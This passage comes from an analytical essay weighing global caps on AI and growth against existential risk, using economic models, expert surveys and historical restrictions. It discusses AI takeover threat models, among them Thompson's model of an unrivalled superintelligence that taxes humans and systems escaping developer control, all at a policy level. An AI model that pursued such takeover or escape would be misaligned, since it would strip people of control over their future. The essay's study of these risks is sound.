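The basic quota did not depend on population, so it allowed Singapore one chip for every 120 people and India one for every 29,000. Most of the poorest countries would never have reached the limit of 50,000 H100s, because that many cost roughly $1.6 billion at 2025 prices. The quotas would mainly have held back countries like India and Brazil, which are large enough to want an AI industry but were not among the closest partners. Companies could apply for separate permissions, so the real limits would have been looser than the basic quota.

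The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, just before companies had to comply with it, and began negotiating with governments individually. In November 2025, for example, it authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Individual deals can be more generous than a quota, but they favour countries with money, energy or strategic importance to offer. A poor country with none of these could at least have relied on a quota.

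### Who would accept the risk?

The costs of a cap fall unevenly, and so do the reasons for taking the risk that it is meant to prevent. Extra consumption is worth more to poor people, so Jones concludes that they would be more willing to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards. This applies to low-income Americans as well as to people in the poorest countries. In his simplest model, using a risky AI for another year is worthwhile as long as:

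yearly risk of extinction × value of a life year < extra growth from AI

An average American values a year of life at six years of consumption. If AI adds 10% growth, they should accept a yearly risk of death of up to 1.7%. With logarithmic utility, someone who consumes a tenth as much values a year of life at about 3.7 years of their own consumption and should accept a risk of up to 2.7%.

That result assumes that the growth reaches both of them. If AI raised the poorer person's consumption by only 4% a year, that person should accept no more than 1.1%, less than the American's limit. Poor people therefore have more reason to oppose the AI-only cap if AI would spread widely, but may have more reason to support it if the gains would stay in rich countries.

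Bostrom makes a similar argument about people who are old or sick. They have less to lose if superintelligence goes wrong, and they may not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer launch. Having younger populations does not necessarily make people in poor countries more patient, because life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. Bostrom says the difference in average remaining years is much smaller but still favours rich countries.

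He then adds an argument from fairness. On a prioritarian view, the same gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. If poor, old and sick people would gain from an earlier launch, giving their interests extra weight makes the best launch date earlier and an AI-only cap harder to justify. An assessor who takes this view should apply the extra weight separately from γ, which only reflects that a dollar does more good for a poor person.

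It is not obvious whether the old or the young are worse off. If having few years left makes someone worse off, the old deserve priority, which favours an earlier launch. But if anyone who reaches about 70 has already had a full life, the young deserve priority, and they have more time to wait. Bostrom rejects the idea that life loses most of its value after 70. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

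These arguments are about what would be good for poor, old and sick people, but nobody has asked most of them what they want. Bostrom acknowledges that their stated preferences might differ from their narrow self-interest. They may, for example, think AI is more dangerous than he does. An AI company would be wrong to treat their poverty as consent to the risk, and an authority that froze their incomes for safety would need their agreement just as much.

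Existing institutions are poorly suited to consulting poorer nations about a cap. According to Chancel and colleagues, Europe, North America and Oceania together have about four times as many votes at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund as they would if votes were proportional to population, while Sub-Saharan Africa and South and South-East Asia have about a quarter as many.

Bothe and colleagues propose a global fund whose regular budget decisions would need the support of 55% of countries, representing 60% of the world's people. If a growth cap needed the same majority, India, China, Indonesia and Pakistan could together block it. The vote would have to happen before the authority gained its monopoly on force, because afterwards the authority could ignore the result.

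## Estimating how much catastrophe the cap prevents

The existential risk a cap prevents is the total risk without the cap minus the total risk with it. If AI would otherwise have a 10% chance of destroying humanity, a cap on AI may reduce the total risk by less than ten percentage points, because someone may break the cap, other dangers remain, and the authority that enforces the cap may itself become a danger.

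Without a cap, the main dangers are an AI takeover, an engineered pandemic and a war between rival powers. Some risk from all three remains under a cap. People also still face natural disasters, dangers they could have averted with defences the cap kept them from inventing, and misrule by the monopoly. The table adds up invented probabilities of existential catastrophe over the next century.

| Cause | No cap | AI-only cap | Zero-growth cap | Tenfold ceiling |
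|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 10% | 2% | 1% | 8% |
| Engineered pandemic | 3% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| War between rivals | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Lasting misrule | 1% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| Total | 16% | 10% | 9% | 14% |
| Credit to the cap | – | 6 points | 7 points | 2 points |

The AI-only cap reduces the risk of AI takeover by eight percentage points but the total risk of catastrophe by only six. It slightly raises the risk from pandemics, because AI would have helped to design vaccines. If the chance of misrule under this cap were 9% instead of 3%, the six-point reduction would disappear. The tenfold ceiling reduces the total risk only a little, because income can hardly grow 10% a year without advanced AI, so the authority would have to allow the technology it fears most.

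Natural disasters are too rare to affect these totals. In 2019, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the record of past disasters and the survival of other mammal species to estimate that the yearly chance of natural causes wiping out humanity is below one in 870,000, or about 0.01% a century.

How much prevention to credit to the cap also depends on whether the monopoly would exist without it. If it would, the monopoly would prevent most wars between rivals and create the danger of misrule even without the cap, so neither effect is due to the cap. In the example, the AI-only cap is then worth seven points. If the monopoly could not survive without the cap, an assessor has to judge the two together.

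### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risk from transition risk. A society faces state risk every year it stays at a given level of technology, such as each year in which large nuclear arsenals exist. It faces transition risk once, when it moves to a new level, such as when developers first switch on an AI system that could escape their control.

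Gan (2026) explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that slower development adds months of state risk but leaves transition risk unchanged, because developers still take the same steps. A pause removes transition risk while it lasts, but state risk continues.

The AI-only cap therefore postpones the transition to advanced AI but does not change nuclear weapons or existing biotechnology. The zero-growth cap avoids most transitions. The tenfold ceiling takes humanity through many transitions in 24 years and then holds it at the level of state risk it has reached.

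Stopping growth is safe only if there is no state risk, meaning risk that persists even without growth. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction. At that rate, the chance of extinction within 1,000 years is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

| Yearly danger | Lost within 100 years | Lost within 1,000 years | Lost within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
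| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Stern's figure was an assumption, and the true danger in a frozen world might be much lower because experience with existing technologies could make them safer. But a restriction can increase state risk by pushing people towards something worse. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of the movement against nuclear power. Demand for electricity kept growing, so delaying nuclear plants led to more coal burning.

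### Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that if any risky technology already exists, further development can reduce risk by bringing protective technology sooner and by making people rich enough to pay more for safety. Economists had often modelled the choice between growth and safety as if stagnation were perfectly safe.

The version of a year earlier, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), *Existential Risk and Growth*, builds the argument in steps. It begins with state risk alone:

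1. Each level of technology has its own yearly danger of catastrophe. The total risk, X, is the yearly danger at each level multiplied by the years spent there, added up over all levels. The chance of surviving for good is e^(−X).
2. Faster growth shortens the time spent at every level. If humanity passes through a dangerous level twice as fast, it runs half the risk there.
3. If the yearly danger never falls towards zero, a catastrophe happens eventually at any speed. If it does fall fast enough for X to be finite, faster growth reduces X.
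4. Permanent stagnation fixes the yearly danger at its present level, so a catastrophe becomes certain in the long run.

Returning to an earlier level of technology would not help either. The yearly risk of catastrophe may have been lower in 1924, but people sent back to that level would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

These steps don't explain why the danger would ever fall. For that, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. If A is the most that society could consume and x is the share it does consume, the yearly danger is:

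danger = constant × A^α × x^β

In their numerical example, α is 1 and β is 2. Suppose technology doubles and society keeps its consumption the same, devoting the rest to safety. Then A doubles and x halves, so the danger is multiplied by 2 × ¼, which halves it without making society poorer.

A poor society gives up no consumption for safety, because extra consumption is worth a lot to it, and its danger rises as technology advances. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and the future they could lose more. At some point the planner starts moving resources into safety, and the danger falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

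The danger falls fast enough to make lasting survival possible only if γ is above 1. In the long run it shrinks each year by:

(β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1) × growth rate

With γ at 1.5 and growth at 2%, that is 0.4% a year. Assuming a γ above 1 therefore makes the welfare loss from lost growth small, but it also makes growth useful for safety.

In the simulation, the yearly risk of existential catastrophe is 0.1% today, rises for about 25 years and then declines. Humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving for good, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Freezing technology at today's level would be safer for a while because it would avoid the coming peak in risk. But the risk would stay at 0.1% a year, and after about 430 years the cumulative chance of catastrophe would exceed 35%, which is more than the total risk under continued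 growth. A 30-year freeze, followed by growth at the old pace, would lower the chance of long-run survival by about two percentage points.

### The safest growth rate

Transition risk complicates the result. Faster growth doesn't change total transition risk if each new technology carries a fixed danger, however quickly it follows the one before, but increases it if technologies are more dangerous when many arrive at once. The December 2025 version concludes that in the second case the growth rate with the least total risk may be finite, but that it stays above zero as long as any state risk remains. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) reproduces this passage.

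Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that this risk-minimising rate could easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes society both wealthier and safer.

An invented example shows how much the estimate depends on transition risk. Suppose humanity becomes safe once its technology has improved a hundredfold, and state risk is 0.1% a year until then. Transition risk rises with the square of the growth rate, so growing five times as fast makes the annual transition risk 25 times as high. At 2% growth, transition risk is 0.01% a year in the low case and 0.1% in the high case.

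| Growth per year | Years until safe | Total risk, low case | Total risk, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | Certain eventually | Certain eventually |
| 1% | 463 | 38% | 44% |
| 2% | 233 | 23% | 37% |
| 6% | 79 | 14% | 55% |
| 10% | 48 | 16% | 72% |
| 20% | 25 | 24% | 92% |

By slowing growth from 10% to 2%, the AI-only cap raises the total risk from 16% to 23% in the low case and cuts it from 72% to 37% in the high case. Nobody has measured transition risk well enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

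### Criticisms of the model

The result can fail if safety doesn't improve when people get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective policies improve on a fixed timetable. Danger then equals the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is the number of years from now. If technology grows like (1 + t)^0.5, humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the chance is zero.

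Actual policy looks far from what the planner would choose. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. Worldwide, that would be more than $800 billion a year. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that about $100 million went specifically to reducing all existential risks in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, because it omits regulation and work that reduces risk but has another main purpose. Even a figure a hundred times higher would be only a little over 1% of what Jones recommends.

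Advanced AI could make it harder for responses to keep up with dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that if a century of progress happens in a decade, people will have far less time to handle a similar range of new challenges. Growiec and Prettner consider a world run by AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk, so the danger rises with consumption. There, a planner with a high γ would essentially never choose advanced AI, however fast it made the economy grow. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the planner can spend wealth on safety only while it remains in charge.

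*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that speeding through the dangerous period may be a mistake if advanced AI makes that period dangerous enough. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.01% a year now, and reaching safety means enduring a risk of 2% a year for 50 years. The chance of catastrophe along the way would be about 63%. Standing still would take 10,000 years to accumulate the same risk, so anyone mainly concerned with the next few thousand years would prefer to stand still.

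Safety might also improve without further growth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes an older model by Jones in which growth competes with safety for inventors but isn't harmful in itself. A cap that moved researchers from building stronger AI to making it safe could then reduce risk even if nobody became richer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner analyze speeding up or slowing down all technology together, and they say their analysis is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. It therefore counts heavily against the zero-growth cap, which gives up vaccines along with weapons, but much less against a compute limit that leaves other research alone.

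Even a targeted limit should be compared with a shorter one. Gan models a period of about 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts. The model uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that development at full speed has a 75% chance of causing catastrophe. A developer could instead build up safety research first and then follow the same development path up to 12 months late. After a 12-month delay, it would need only an eighth of its compute to keep to that path, rather than half, because its compute quadruples in a year.

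In one version of this plan, the risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. A cap lasting decades could then prevent at most the remaining eight percentage points of risk. The plan depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody knows. If that research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could both hold the danger to roughly 1% a month and finish within the deadline.

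### A monopoly without rivals

Much of the danger from AI may come from competition, because a developer that stops to test its system can lose to one that doesn't. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though they can expect success to leave them worse off. Consolidation improves welfare in some of the cases they study. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but whether it also makes that AI more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical number. A compute cap might therefore delay AI and still make its arrival more dangerous.

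A monopoly resembles Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner more closely than today's governments do, because it can pay for safety without the risk that a rival will overtake it. But that is a reason for a well-run monopoly to allow growth, since it could use the extra wealth to make the world safer.

A monopoly might also make stagnation much less dangerous. If it dismantled nuclear arsenals and closely guarded the most dangerous laboratories, it might reduce state risk from 0.1% a year to 0.001%. The chance of catastrophe over 1,000 years would then fall from 63% to about 1%. The model's long-run conclusion would still hold, because any constant danger eventually proves fatal, but that could take a hundred thousand years. This would require the monopoly itself to have almost no chance of a civil war, a disastrous mistake or a rebellion in any given year.

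### Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

The best argument for such a monopoly is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. In a 2019 paper of that name, he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he asks what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb from everyday materials.

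The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make civilisation's devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from secretly causing harm, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that some would choose destruction.

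In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) describes a similar danger. He uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to cause a catastrophe, such as a deadly pandemic. He says no such recipe is known today, but thinks people will probably discover one if science continues under present institutions, and sooner with superintelligence. Defences could make some recipes harmless, but others might work despite any defence, in which case only stopping the research that leads to them would help.

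Ordinary policing would struggle with a recipe of this kind. If one person in a million wanted to use it, about 8,000 people worldwide would, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight. Growth would not help if no amount of spending could reduce the danger. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula, this happens when β is no greater than α, which makes a catastrophe unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero.

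The vulnerable world hypothesis supports surveillance and global government more directly than it supports a growth cap. A compute limit would help only if discovering or using the black ball took a lot of compute, and an income limit would do little against a weapon that was cheap to make. The hypothesis also concerns devastation, for which Bostrom's threshold is roughly the death of 15% of humanity or a halving of world GDP for more than a decade. Civilisation could recover from many such disasters, so preventing one is worth less than preventing an existential catastrophe.

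### The danger of a tyrannical singleton

The economist Bryan Caplan's 2008 chapter *The Totalitarian Threat* gives the strongest argument that control would itself add risk. He observes that past totalitarian regimes didn't last. Nazi Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China changed course under later leaders, who could see that freer countries were richer. A world government would have no foreign enemy to defeat it and no freer, richer neighbour for its leaders to compare it with. Surveillance, longer lives for rulers and loyalty screening could make it still more stable.

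Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25% if it falls to one. These are one person's guesses, but they show how much he thinks unification matters.

If such a regime were as bad as extinction, a monopoly would have to prevent a lot of other risk to make up for it. Unification adds 20 percentage points to his overall estimate. A monopoly that halved a state risk of 0.1% a year would cut the cumulative risk over 1,000 years from 63% to 39%, which barely outweighs that increase. This comparison somewhat overstates the harm of a monopoly, because people can recover from a tyranny that ends, and many of its subjects might still have lives worth living.

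A minimal singleton would not be totalitarian, but keeping it minimal may be hard if a long compute cap requires it to monitor researchers and home computers. Anyone who campaigned to lift the cap could also look like a threat to its supremacy. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* quotes the AI researcher Nora Belrose, who fears that the world government needed to enforce an AI ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

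The essay cites the regulation of nuclear power as a milder precedent. That regulation probably slowed American growth for 45 years, but other industries kept growing and there was no catastrophe. This is reassuring about narrow national rules, but it is weak evidence about an authority that no voter or foreign government could remove.

### Expert estimates of AI catastrophe

Estimates of AI risk depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), one of the best-known surveys, received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, though not all answered every question. In another of the best-known surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters exchanged arguments over several months. Superforecasters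 are people with an unusually good record of predicting shorter-term events.

| Respondents | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers | The same outcome, caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI | 10% |
| Tournament specialists | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
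| Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

Individual estimates vary much more widely. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has put the chance of catastrophe below 0.01%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put it above 99%. In the survey of AI researchers, a minority gave very high figures, which raised the average answer for the next 100 years to about 14%, compared with a median of 5%.

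The answers are also somewhat inconsistent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together, yet its median was twice as high. Different groups of researchers answered the two questions, and the wording probably influenced their answers. Only about 15% of the people invited took part in the survey, and both surveys are older than today's most capable AI systems.

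Even a perfectly accurate estimate of this kind would be of little help in working out how much a cap would reduce the risk. Suppose one researcher puts AI risk at 20% and thinks it comes mainly from haste, so that an AI-only cap would reduce it to 8%. Another puts it at 60% but expects someone to build the same dangerous system in secret, and thinks the cap would reduce it only to 57%. The second researcher thinks the risk is three times as high, but expects the cap to reduce it by only 3 percentage points, compared with 12 for the first.

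The surveys give a rough upper limit on how much a cap could reduce the risk of extinction from AI. If AI has a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, a cap can lower the risk over that period by at most three percentage points. Using the median superforecaster's estimate, the limit is 0.38 points. Neither figure includes disasters that leave survivors without a future worth having, some of which a cap might also prevent.

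People rarely estimate the risk in a world without advanced AI. In the same forum essay, the blogger Scott Alexander does, giving a chance of more than 50% that, without AI, within 100 years "we end up dead or careening towards Venezuela". But his figure combines extinction with national decline, so an assessor can't subtract it from an estimate of AI catastrophe.

A useful survey would ask each person for two probabilities of existential catastrophe over the same period, one with a specified cap and one without it. Both would have to cover every cause, including misrule by whoever enforced the cap. Researchers could then compare the difference between them with the cap's break-even risk, the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the welfare lost under the cap.

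## Judging whether a temporary cap would be lifted

The draft treaties on AI call for a review every three years, and Goertzel's AI Nanny must give up power within 200 years. These terms show what the designers intended, but how long a cap lasts depends on whoever has the power to lift it. A monopoly that caps growth to keep its position may lose that position when the cap ends. Because a longer cap does more harm to welfare, anyone assessing a cap has to estimate its actual duration.

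One way to judge whether a temporary cap would be lifted is to estimate the chance that each review ends it. If that chance stays the same and reviews come every three years, the cap lasts an average of three years divided by the chance.

| Chance that a review ends the cap | Average duration | Chance the cap outlasts 30 years | Chance it outlasts 99 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 years | 0.1% | Almost zero |
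| 10% | 30 years | 35% | 3% |
| 2% | 150 years | 82% | 51% |

Nobody will know precisely how likely a cap is to be lifted in any three-year period, but the estimate should fall while the cap stays in force. If an assessor begins by thinking that 10% and 2% are equally likely to be the right figure, the probability that it is 2% rises to about 70% after 30 years with the cap still in force, and to about 94% after 99 years. So the longer a cap has already lasted, the longer it will probably continue.

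Whether the cap would be lifted also depends on the reason for it. If the monopoly fears unsafe AI, that reason may eventually disappear because researchers may make AI safe. Fear of rivals would always remain a reason for the cap, because a new rival could always emerge, and safe, obedient AI would make that rival more formidable.

### Rulers who block technology

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, model rulers who might lose power if they let their economy develop, because innovations often erode the advantages that keep a ruler in office. They call this the "political replacement effect". Rulers are unlikely to block development if they face strong competition, since a ruler who holds the country back may fall anyway. They are also unlikely to block it if they are so entrenched that change cannot remove them. They are most likely to block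 it when they have few competitors but could still lose power.

Threats from abroad make blocking growth less attractive to rulers, because a backward country is easier to defeat. In the early nineteenth century the Russian government built few railways, partly because it feared social unrest. It changed its policy after losing the Crimean War in 1856.

A singleton seems as entrenched as a ruler can be, and this theory predicts that it would allow growth if it would be secure without the cap. But if it is secure only because the cap keeps everyone else weak, lifting the cap would move it into the middle range of entrenchment, where rulers block growth.

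Smaller monopolies can also keep a cap in place. *Monopoly Rights* (Prescott and Parente, 1997) models an economy in which a group of workers or other suppliers in each industry has the sole right to serve firms that use a particular production process. These groups keep inferior methods in use. In the model, abolishing their rights could roughly triple output without additional inputs, whereas other studies had put the cost of monopoly at a few percent of output at most. *Monopoly Rights can Reduce Income Big Time* (Herrendorf and Teixeira) similarly finds that such groups block efficient technology when they control the industries that make capital goods. Machines then cost more, and the economy has fewer of them.

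The tripling is a theoretical result, but histories of real industries also show large losses. The Minneapolis Fed's *New and Larger Costs of Monopoly and Tariffs* reports that productivity often doubled within a few years after a monopoly ended, and that the inputs wasted under monopoly had been worth as much as 20–30% of an industry's value added.

A growth cap would create protected groups of this kind. If only a few laboratories were allowed to use large amounts of compute for medicine, they would lose that privilege when the cap ended, and the cap's inspectors would lose their jobs. Even if growth posed no threat to the authority, its advisers might have a strong interest in finding another reason to keep the cap.

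### Rulers who want growth

Olson (1993) sets out the opposing theory in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. He argues that under anarchy "roving bandits" take whatever they find, so people have little reason to produce. A bandit who settles down and monopolises theft can do better by taking a regular share as tax. He then gains from keeping the peace and providing public goods, because both increase the output he taxes. Olson calls this an encompassing interest. It depends on the ruler feeling secure. A ruler who expects to fall soon gains more by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in the time he has left.

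Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies the argument to a superintelligence that cares nothing for people, has no rivals and wants something they produce, such as zinc. If it takes everything now, people will produce less later. It therefore taxes them instead when:

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is what the superintelligence gets by taking everything in the first year, s is what it gets in each year after that, T is the yearly tax it could collect instead, and δ measures how much next year's income counts compared with this year's. If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, taxing is at least as good for it as taking everything when δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a machine that can live indefinitely to be patient enough. He still thinks people would be better off with several superintelligences, because they could move to whichever took least.

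The argument works only if human output is worth having. Thompson argues that a superintelligence has better uses for its computing power than making zinc, so it would leave such work to people. But it might build simple machines for that work, and it might want the land and energy that people use. His model also explains only why a monopolist would let people stay productive. In the model, people can never threaten the machine, so it has no reason to fear their growth.

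### Which theory fits a growth cap

A simple calculation combines the two theories. Suppose a ruler always takes the same share of output and regards losing power as being as bad as death. The ruler gains by lifting the cap if:

(1 − p) × value of ruling without the cap > value of ruling with it

The table shows the largest extra chance of losing power, p, that each of two kinds of ruler would accept. It compares outcomes in a single year, 50 years from now. To the first ruler, ten times as much output is ten times as good. The second has Jones's utility function with γ = 2 and starts with the consumption of an average American.

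| Cap | Output without the cap, as a multiple of output with it | Ruler with unlimited appetite | Ruler with human tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-growth cap | 117 | 99% | 14% |
| AI-only cap | 44 | 98% | 5% |
| Tenfold ceiling | 12 | 91% | 1% |

Real rulers are already much richer than the average American, so they would accept even less risk. On these assumptions, a human ruler has less reason to lift a cap than an acquisitive machine does, provided the machine still needs human output. The tenfold ceiling, which looks the most generous, is also the hardest cap to remove, because a ruler who is ten times richer has little left to gain. It also doesn't bind for 24 years, so eight three-yearly reviews could pass before many people had a reason to object.

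A minimal singleton collects little tax, so it gains almost no revenue from growth. Unless it values people's welfare for its own sake, even a tiny threat to its position is a reason to keep the cap. Olson's argument is therefore weakest for the kind of singleton that would otherwise be most tolerable to live under.

### Three historical limits

In 1371 the first Ming emperor forbade private overseas trade. He faced pirates and the remnants of his defeated rivals on China's coast, and he wanted foreign trade to pass through official missions. The ban outlasted his reign by more than a century and a half. Smuggling grew, and in the 1550s armed traders and pirates raided the coast heavily. In 1567 the court allowed private merchants to sail from a port in Fujian if they bought licences and paid duties, though it still forbade trade with Japan.

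The wish for revenue fits Olson's theory, but it took nearly 200 years to prevail, by which time smugglers had made the ban hard to enforce. Historians disagree about how strictly officials applied the ban and how much it harmed China. Most of China's economy was domestic, and Kenneth Pomeranz argued in 2000 that the richest parts of China kept pace with the richest parts of Europe until the late eighteenth century.

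Japan's Tokugawa shoguns imposed tighter limits in the 1630s. They forbade Japanese people to travel abroad, expelled the Portuguese and stopped regional lords from owning large ships. From 1641 the only Europeans they admitted were Dutch traders on a small island at Nagasaki. The shoguns feared Christianity and feared that lords in western Japan would use foreign trade to buy weapons.

Japan had more than two centuries of peace and a good deal of commercial growth at home, but it fell far behind in steam power and heavy weapons. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the shogunate relaxed its limits, letting the lords build large ships and signing treaties that opened ports. By 1868 an alliance led by two western domains, Satsuma and Choshu, had overthrown the shogunate. The shoguns therefore had good reason to fear ending the limits, as the theory of political replacement would predict.

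Historians dispute how closed Japan was. Ronald Toby and others stress its continuing trade and diplomacy with Korea, the Ryukyu Islands and Chinese merchants, and the word usually translated as "closed country" dates only from 1801. The cost of restricting trade is also uncertain. Daniel Bernhofen and John Brown estimated in 2005 that, just before Japan opened to trade, the restrictions cost it at most 8–9% of its income. Their estimate omits the technology that Japan might have adopted earlier, which is probably the larger loss and more relevant to a growth cap.

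The members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to remove its time limit. States such as Italy and West Germany had not wanted to bind themselves forever, so the treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Indonesia and several other states proposed renewing it for 25 years at a time, but in May 1995 the members extended it indefinitely without a vote.

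The members also adopted principles on disarmament and strengthened the five-yearly reviews, but the review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. Critics of the extension say that states without nuclear weapons gave up their best means of pressing the nuclear powers to disarm. Defenders reply that more states would have kept the option of building a bomb if the treaty could have lapsed. Analysts also disagree about how far American lobbying decided the outcome. But many of the countries that the treaty restricted favoured making it permanent, so a temporary cap might become permanent even if no ruler clings to power.

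Three cases are far too few to estimate a probability, and a different choice of cases might suggest the opposite. None of these limits was worldwide in the way a singleton's would be. The Ming court could not control its whole coast, the shoguns could not stop an American fleet, and any member can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice.

### Losing the competition between states

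Bostrom's 2005 essay on singletons explains why this difference matters. If one state stagnates, other states may overtake it, invade it or intervene in it. Its people may emigrate, and discoveries made elsewhere may reach it. People can also see that other societies are doing better and demand reform. In Japan, for example, Dutch traders brought in Western science and an American fleet forced a change of policy. A bad singleton would have no other societies to correct it in these ways.

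A good singleton might deliberately maintain varied societies within its territory. If it capped growth, it could exempt one region and let everyone else see the results. But if the cap exists to stop rivals, an exempt region that grew 10% a year would soon look like a rival. The singleton could exempt a region too small to threaten it, though a small region might not have enough researchers to show what faster growth would bring.

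Palladium's essay against singletons suggests that a cap would not last in any case. Without an outside enemy, it argues, armies, intelligence agencies, industries and cities would stop cooperating and compete for power, sometimes by war. It also uses logical theorems about the limits of self-reference to suggest that even a superintelligence could not keep itself unified. Those theorems concern what formal systems can prove, so they give little support to a forecast about politics. Empires have lasted for centuries despite their factions, and a cap that lasted as long would have time to do most of its harm.

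If Palladium is right, the cap would probably end at a bad time. A faction preparing for a civil war would have strong reason to exceed the limits in secret and little reason to test its AI carefully. An assessor should therefore estimate the chance that a cap ends in an orderly way separately from the chance that it collapses.

### Pauses that do harm

In his 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence, Bostrom lists ways a pause on AI could backfire. One is that a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or that authorities keep extending it without declaring it permanent.

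A temporary pause could be extended indefinitely even if everyone sincerely wanted it to end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to swim but balks at the cold water. Whenever the launch date arrives, people may think "not today" and set another. The people in charge at any given time may also be neither very old nor very sick, so waiting a few decades suits them, and their successors will have the same reason to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but the danger is greater with a single dominant actor or an international body that has wide discretion.

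Bostrom describes a pause in which the leading AI developer alone uses up its lead to take extra precautions. That pause ends when a competitor catches up, whereas a strictly enforced global ban has no such limit because nobody may continue the work. Bostrom also expects a government moratorium to last longer if it grows out of a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

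Enforcing a pause may require a strong control apparatus, which could push the world towards totalitarian rule, itself a possible catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. The apparatus also affects how long the cap lasts, because officials who can monitor every large computer can also monitor people campaigning to lift the cap, which would end the officials' jobs.

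Bostrom also warns of an overhang, progress that accumulates during a pause and takes effect all at once when the pause ends. Suppose nobody may build new frontier systems for ten years, but each year algorithms become three times as efficient and chips deliver 1.4 times as much computing per dollar. When the pause ended, the same money would buy about 1.7 million times as much effective compute as when it began. Even if algorithms improved more slowly under the cap, the jump could be enormous. Society would also have had no practice living with systems of intermediate strength.

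The authority could shrink the overhang by also restricting research on algorithms and chips, as the draft treaties do. If it allows the research, lifting the cap becomes more dangerous every year, which is another reason to delay lifting it. Lifting the cap in stages may be the best compromise. Raising the limit on effective compute tenfold a year would spread a 1.7-million-fold jump over about six years, though someone would have to enforce each stage.

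### Safeguards without an outside enforcer

A cap with an expiry date ends by default, but expiry dates have a mixed record in ordinary politics. The United States Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and did not let the other two lapse until 2020. Britain brought back income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure, and Parliament has renewed it ever since.

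A law with an end date can expire because courts and officials will stop enforcing it after that date. A ruler with a monopoly on force can ignore the date. For about three centuries, Roman dictators generally obeyed a six-month limit on their time in office. In 82 BC Sulla used his army to become dictator without a time limit, though he later resigned. Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, and his rule ended when assassins killed him.

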